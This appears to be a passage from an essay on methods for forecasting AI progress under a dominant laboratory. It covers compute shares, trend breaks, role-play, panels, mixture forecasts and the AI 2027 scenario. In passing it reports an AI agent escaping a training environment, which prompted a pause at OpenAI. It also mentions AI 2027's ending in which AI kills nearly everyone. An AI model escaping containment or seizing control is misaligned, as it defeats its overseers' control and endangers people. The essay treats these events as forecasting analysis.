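Investors have so far accepted a small delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning after news of its waiting period and postponed training. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay costs far less than a year-long one.

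Governments can overrule the leader, and they can make a slowdown last by binding every laboratory at once. According to Constantin, OpenAI responded to an agent's escape from a training environment by halting work on its strongest models in September, which the company says came at "a real competitive cost". The company argues that cautious laboratories will fall behind without shared rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree. American rules alone would leave China free to continue, which is why Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

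The most direct limit on a voluntary slowdown is a close rival. If the leader stops and the next laboratory continues at its usual pace, the frontier stands still only until the rival catches up, so the delay is the length of the pause or of the lead, whichever is shorter. Fable 5.2's five-point lead in November amounted to about four months, so a one-year pause by Anthropic alone would have delayed the public frontier by about four months. A laboratory with a two-year lead could hold the frontier still for two years. Epoch AI pointed out at the end of 2025 that a company that stopped improving would soon have little to sell, because models that run on a personal computer matched the frontier within a year.

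## Which forecasting methods suit a world with a dominant actor?

A laboratory with a two-year lead could slow down, continue at the same pace or speed up, and a line fitted to past data describes only the second case. To account for the other two, forecasters can model each laboratory separately, watch for breaks in the trend, role-play the leader's decisions, write scenarios or ask a panel. Of these methods, only role-play has a track record of forecasting decisions made by a few powerful parties, and none of those decisions concerned AI.

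### Adding up the laboratories

An actor-level model forecasts each laboratory's inputs and then adds them up. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading laboratories had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. If each repeated its 2025 growth rate, they would have about 118 million by the end of 2027. Extrapolating their combined total gives only about 107 million, because this method leaves out the rising share of the fastest growers.

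Either figure may be impossible. The world's stock was about 16 million. In two years it would reach 144 million if it tripled each year, but only 100 million if it grew 2.5-fold each year. An actor-level model therefore needs a limit on the actors' combined total and a rule for whose orders go unfilled when orders exceed supply.

Modelling laboratories separately lets a forecaster use their plans. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so reaching 10 to 13 gigawatts would be a five- to sevenfold increase. Two more years of growth at the 2025 rate would multiply its compute by 20. For the planned capacity to deliver that much compute, chips would have to do three to four times as much work per watt, so the plan points to slower growth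 than the trend does.

One published forecast of this kind looks roughly right so far. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the largest two or three laboratories would each have 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5% to 10%. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025. If its compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, it will have 19% at the end of 2027.

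Forecasting each component separately doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast of the total. Forecasting OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue separately in August 2026 would hardly have been more accurate than extending their combined growth. Kirstin Hubrich, an economist at the European Central Bank, found in 2005 that adding up forecasts for the components of euro-area inflation didn't reliably beat forecasting inflation as a whole. Each component forecast adds its own estimation error, and growth rates for AI laboratories are estimated from only two or three yearly figures.

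### Fitting a line after a break

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in the 1990s that sudden shifts in the level or growth of a series cause most of the serious failures in economic forecasting. One of their remedies is to move the forecast to start from the newest observation. If a leader releases a model it had held back and the record jumps seven points, this correction raises the whole forecast by seven points, whether the jump is real or a measurement error.

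Forecasters can also drop old data, but this makes the slope less certain. For n evenly spaced observations with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the fitted slope is

σ × √(12/(n(n² − 1))) per interval

Halving the number of observations makes a trend's estimated slope almost three times as uncertain. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that a forecaster who knows when a trend broke may still do better by including some data from before the break.

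Suppose the record score on ECI rises by 8 points a year and then by 15, roughly as it did around 2024. One year after the change, a forecaster fits a line to quarterly scores, each with a random error of 2 points. The table gives the errors in the slope, in points a year. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two errors.

| Data in the fit | Slope too low by | Random error | Typical total error |
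|---|---|---|---|
| Since the break | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| From 3 months before | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| From 1 year before | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| From 2 years before | 5.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Including three months of data from before a break improves the forecast, but including two years of it doubles the error. In practice, nobody knows the date of a break that precisely. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the 2024 acceleration was 17 months wide.

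Averaging across windows avoids having to choose one. The average of the four slopes in the table has a typical error of at most 2.8 points a year, which is worse than the best window but far better than the longest. The geometric mean of the three time-horizon forecasts based on METR's doubling times is 49 hours at the end of 2026.

All these techniques correct a forecast after the leader has acted. In 2006 Pesaran, Timmermann and Davide Pettenuzzo also allowed for new breaks during the forecast period, and estimated the likely size of these breaks from earlier ones. Their method worked for American interest rates, which have a long history of breaks, but AI capability has perhaps one, which leaves little to estimate from.

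### Acting out the decision

In 1999 New Zealand split its state electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so its executives played the rival managers in trading simulations. The results contradicted the executives' beliefs, and the executives ignored them. A manager later told the forecasting researcher Kesten Green that the simulations had predicted what happened.

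Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested role-playing as a forecasting method on six real conflicts. Students read a description of a dispute, took roles and negotiated in groups, usually for up to an hour. Other students read the same material and picked the most likely decision from a list. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, experts in the mathematics of strategic choice, and 21 sent forecasts. The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the other students 28%.

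Critics suggested that the conflicts might not suit game theory. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had chosen to forecast themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts in the combined results.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging | Game theorists | Role-players |
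|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
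| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen only 0.4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The role-players' most common answer was right in seven of the eight, while the game theorists' was right in three. Experience didn't help the game theorists. Those with at least five years of it were right 29% of the time, compared with 38% for the others.

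The comparison is less fair to game theorists than it looks. The later study dropped one of the original six conflicts, between a drug company and its customers, because nobody played the customers, so the parties never interacted. That was reasonable, but judging by the published averages, game theorists got that case right about four times in five. Green also found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models, so the study tested their judgement more than it tested game theory.

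Eight conflicts are a small sample, and for six of them Green or a colleague wrote the list of options after the dispute ended. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Green's collaborator Scott Armstrong supplied much of the role-play data in the first study, and he wrote in *Assessing Game Theory* that forecasting studies seldom find such large improvements.

Acting out the interaction seems to matter. For *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting it out. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, little better than guessing. A cheaper alternative is to ask experts for similar past conflicts and base the forecast on how those conflicts ended. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasts made this way were right 45% of the time.

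Role-play suits decisions with a few known parties and a short list of options. For example, it is well suited to forecasting whether the leading laboratories will accept OpenAI's proposed limits on capability. Several groups could each play the heads of three laboratories and an American official, and a forecaster could count how many groups reach an agreement. Role-play is less useful for predicting how many chips a laboratory will buy. It also would not have warned American analysts in 1960 about a Soviet decision they didn't know existed.

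### AI 2027 and its single leader

A scenario can cover many decisions at once, but it specifies details that will mostly turn out wrong. AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and far better than people at every mental task by December. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down enough to stay in control.

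The AI 2027 scenario centres on one company, but its dates depend heavily on trends. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, notes that the scenario's time-horizon curve rises from 4 hours to two years and seven months during 2026 alone. Each doubling in the scenario comes faster than the last. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) raises many objections to this modelling. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, agrees that the accelerating curve lacks justification, and its author had set the chance of such growth to about zero when running the code.

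Inference Magazine's reviewer accepted that excellent coding agents were coming soon but doubted how much they would speed up research. The scenario assumes that superhuman programmers would make research five times as fast. The reviewer expected between 1.2 and 3 times, because laboratories run short of chips for experiments before they run short of programmers. The reviewer also doubted that an AI lead would give one country a decisive advantage.

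Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained why it has a single leader in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). When the group began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and it was natural to assume it would stay there. The race looked closer by publication, but changing the number of leaders would have meant rewriting the whole story. Lifland thinks the group could have foreseen a close race if it had realised that no company would hold most of the compute. Modelling each company's supply of chips might therefore have led the group to write a closer race.

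AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which is the source for the first four outcomes below. The last comes from the group's August update.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
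| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Rivals' distance behind the leader | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its main AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August |

In February 2026, AI Futures Project judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, it put the figure at 70% to 90%. The two estimates aren't directly comparable because the later one left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the programming score that the scenario had overestimated.

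Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts have moved in both directions. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything had slipped from 2028 to about 2030. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group considers coding automated when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

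The group's newer methods still extend trends. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and placed automated coding at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which moves the date to November 2027. Those surveys used different samples and averages, and they cover only one company. If Anthropic's research has sped up more than its rivals', this trend describes only the leading company.

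Two other methods, based on revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three and ran them through the same model.

AI 2027 predicted more concentration than there was, at least up to mid-2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) erred in the same direction. A 2026 scorecard of the same name lists the prediction that open-source models would fade as the essay's clearest miss. Two forecasts by people with similar views can't establish a general bias, but they are a reason to check a single-leader scenario against one with several leaders, such as the one by Steven Veld that AI Futures Project published in January 2026.

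The group now states that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Stating this makes the forecasts clearer, but they leave out the main choice a dominant actor would have, which is whether to slow down. A forecaster predicting what will actually happen has to get the chance of a slowdown from another source.

### Asking a panel

Panels can supply such probabilities, though their record on AI is mixed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI laboratories announced gold-medal results in July 2025.

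Panels can overestimate AI progress as well as underestimate it. In a 2025 survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants expected a year-end score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model got 81%. The same participants underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half. A forecaster therefore can't correct a panel just by raising all its estimates.

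Analysts who publish yearly predictions have a longer record. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its predictions made between 2018 and 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. We can't tell whether a 48% success rate reflects good or bad judgement without knowing how likely each prediction was, and the analysts chose which predictions to make.

Forecasting panels rarely answer questions about concentration. AI Futures Project's description of its 2026 survey lists benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, but not the gap between laboratories. Prediction markets take bets on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month. Their prices estimate the chance that a company will lead, but not how far ahead it will be or what it hasn't released.

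A conditional question would be more useful. The organiser of a forecasting panel could ask for the chance that one laboratory is at least a year ahead by the end of 2028, and then how fast the frontier will grow if that happens and if it doesn't. If the two growth forecasts are nearly the same, the panel doesn't expect concentration to affect the trend much. The organiser can score only the growth forecast whose condition is met, so testing such forecasts takes many questions.

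### A forecast with three branches

Forecasters can combine these methods in a mixed forecast, which gives each possible course a probability. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how much the compute used in the largest training run will grow over two years. They might assign a 70% probability to the present trend of fourfold growth a year, 20% to a slowdown by the leader to twofold growth a year, and 10% to a surge to eightfold growth a year. Over two years, compute would grow 16-fold, fourfold or 64-fold, respectively.

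Before any other uncertainty, the mean is

0.7 × 16 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 64 = 18.4

Growth within each branch will also vary. Suppose it follows a lognormal distribution and lands within a factor of 1.5 of the branch's central value about two thirds of the time. The table compares the plain extrapolation with several sets of weights.

| Weights (trend, slowdown, surge) | Median | Mean | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
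|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% (plain extrapolation) | 16 | 17 | 8 | 31 |
| 85%, 10%, 5% | 16 | 19 | 4 | 42 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 15 | 20 | 3 | 64 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 11 | 17 | 3 | 64 |
| 70%, 10%, 20% | 17 | 26 | 4 | 84 |

With the original weights, the mixed forecast has almost the same median as the plain extrapolation and a mean about 15% higher, but its range is far wider. The plain extrapolation puts the chance of growth below fourfold at about one in 3,000, while the mixed forecast puts it at one in ten. Plain extrapolation works nearly as well for someone who needs a single best guess, but it could badly mislead someone planning power stations or safety rules for a sudden surge.

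The median and the mean depend on different weights. Doubling the weight on a slowdown lowers the median from 15 to 11, while doubling the weight on a surge, with the extra weight taken from the slowdown, raises the mean from 20 to 26. The growth rates also matter: if a surge meant sixfold growth a year instead of eightfold, the 95th percentile would drop from 64 to about 40.

The example also assumes that the leader follows the same course in both years. If it chose independently each year with the same probabilities, the mean would fall to 17, and the chance of two slow years would be 4% instead of 20%.

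Past trend breaks give little guidance on the right weights. Epoch AI's capability data show one clear break in four years, which suggests a 39% chance of at least one more in the next two years. But that estimate rests on a single event, so its 90% interval runs from about 3% to 91%. The break also came from a new technique rather than a dominant laboratory's change of plan.

Other methods can reduce this uncertainty. A panel can estimate the chance of a long lead by answering conditional questions, and role-play can suggest what a leader would do with one. An actor-level model can limit how large a surge is plausible. If the leader's stock of chips grows 16-fold in two years, a 64-fold larger training run would have to use four times the share of those chips or run four times as long. Forecasters can also take announcements into account. The proposals of autumn 2026 are a reason to put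 more weight on a slowdown, though companies don't always carry out what they propose.

### Evidence that should change the weights

Forecasters should update the weight on each branch according to how likely the new evidence was under that branch. Suppose the leader postpones its next large training run by six months. The forecaster thinks this had a 10% chance if the trend was continuing, 50% in a slowdown and 5% in a surge. Multiplying these chances by the current weights of 70%, 20% and 10% gives 0.07, 0.10 and 0.005. Dividing each result by their sum gives new weights of 40%, 57% and 3%.

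Most indicators of concentration are less specific about the direction of change. A long lead, for example, makes both a slowdown and a surge more likely, so forecasters should give the trend less weight and widen the forecast on both sides. The thresholds below are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Points towards concentration | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest laboratory's share of the world's AI compute | Above 25% and rising | Below 15% at the end of 2027 |
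| Lead over the nearest rival | More than 9 months on several measures | Rivals match each new record within 3 months |
| Delay between internal use and public release | Over 6 months and growing | A month or less |
| Spread of techniques | Rivals need over a year to reproduce a major advance | Open-weight models stay within 6 months of the frontier |
| One laboratory's share of research | Most major advances start there, and only its research speeds up | Several laboratories find the same methods and speed up together |

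A forecaster shouldn't count these indicators as five separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the initial probability that one laboratory will dominate is 10%, and each indicator is twice as likely to appear if it will as if it won't. Five independent indicators would raise the probability to 78%. If all five reflected the same fact, such as one very good model, the probability would rise only to 18%.

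Compute shares are the easiest to follow, but a change in what the data cover can look like a real shift in shares. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* starts its series on chip ownership in 2024 because the data include Google's own chips only from 2023. An earlier start would have shown a false jump in Google's share.

Forecasters need help from the laboratories to measure release delays. AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026, 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5. Lifland expects close competition to shorten such delays, so a growing delay would suggest that the leader is no longer under much pressure from rivals. It could also reflect a safety problem, as Anthropic said it did with Mythos Preview, so a forecaster would need to check whether rivals with similar models also waited.

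An actor's share of research is the hardest share to measure and may matter most. Published papers are a poor guide, since a laboratory that is pulling ahead has good reason to stop publishing. It would help to have comparable surveys of how much AI helps with coding at several laboratories, and outside evaluators who could see which methods each laboratory already has. If the evaluators kept finding the same unpublished methods at different laboratories, much of the leader's apparent advantage would probably be temporary.
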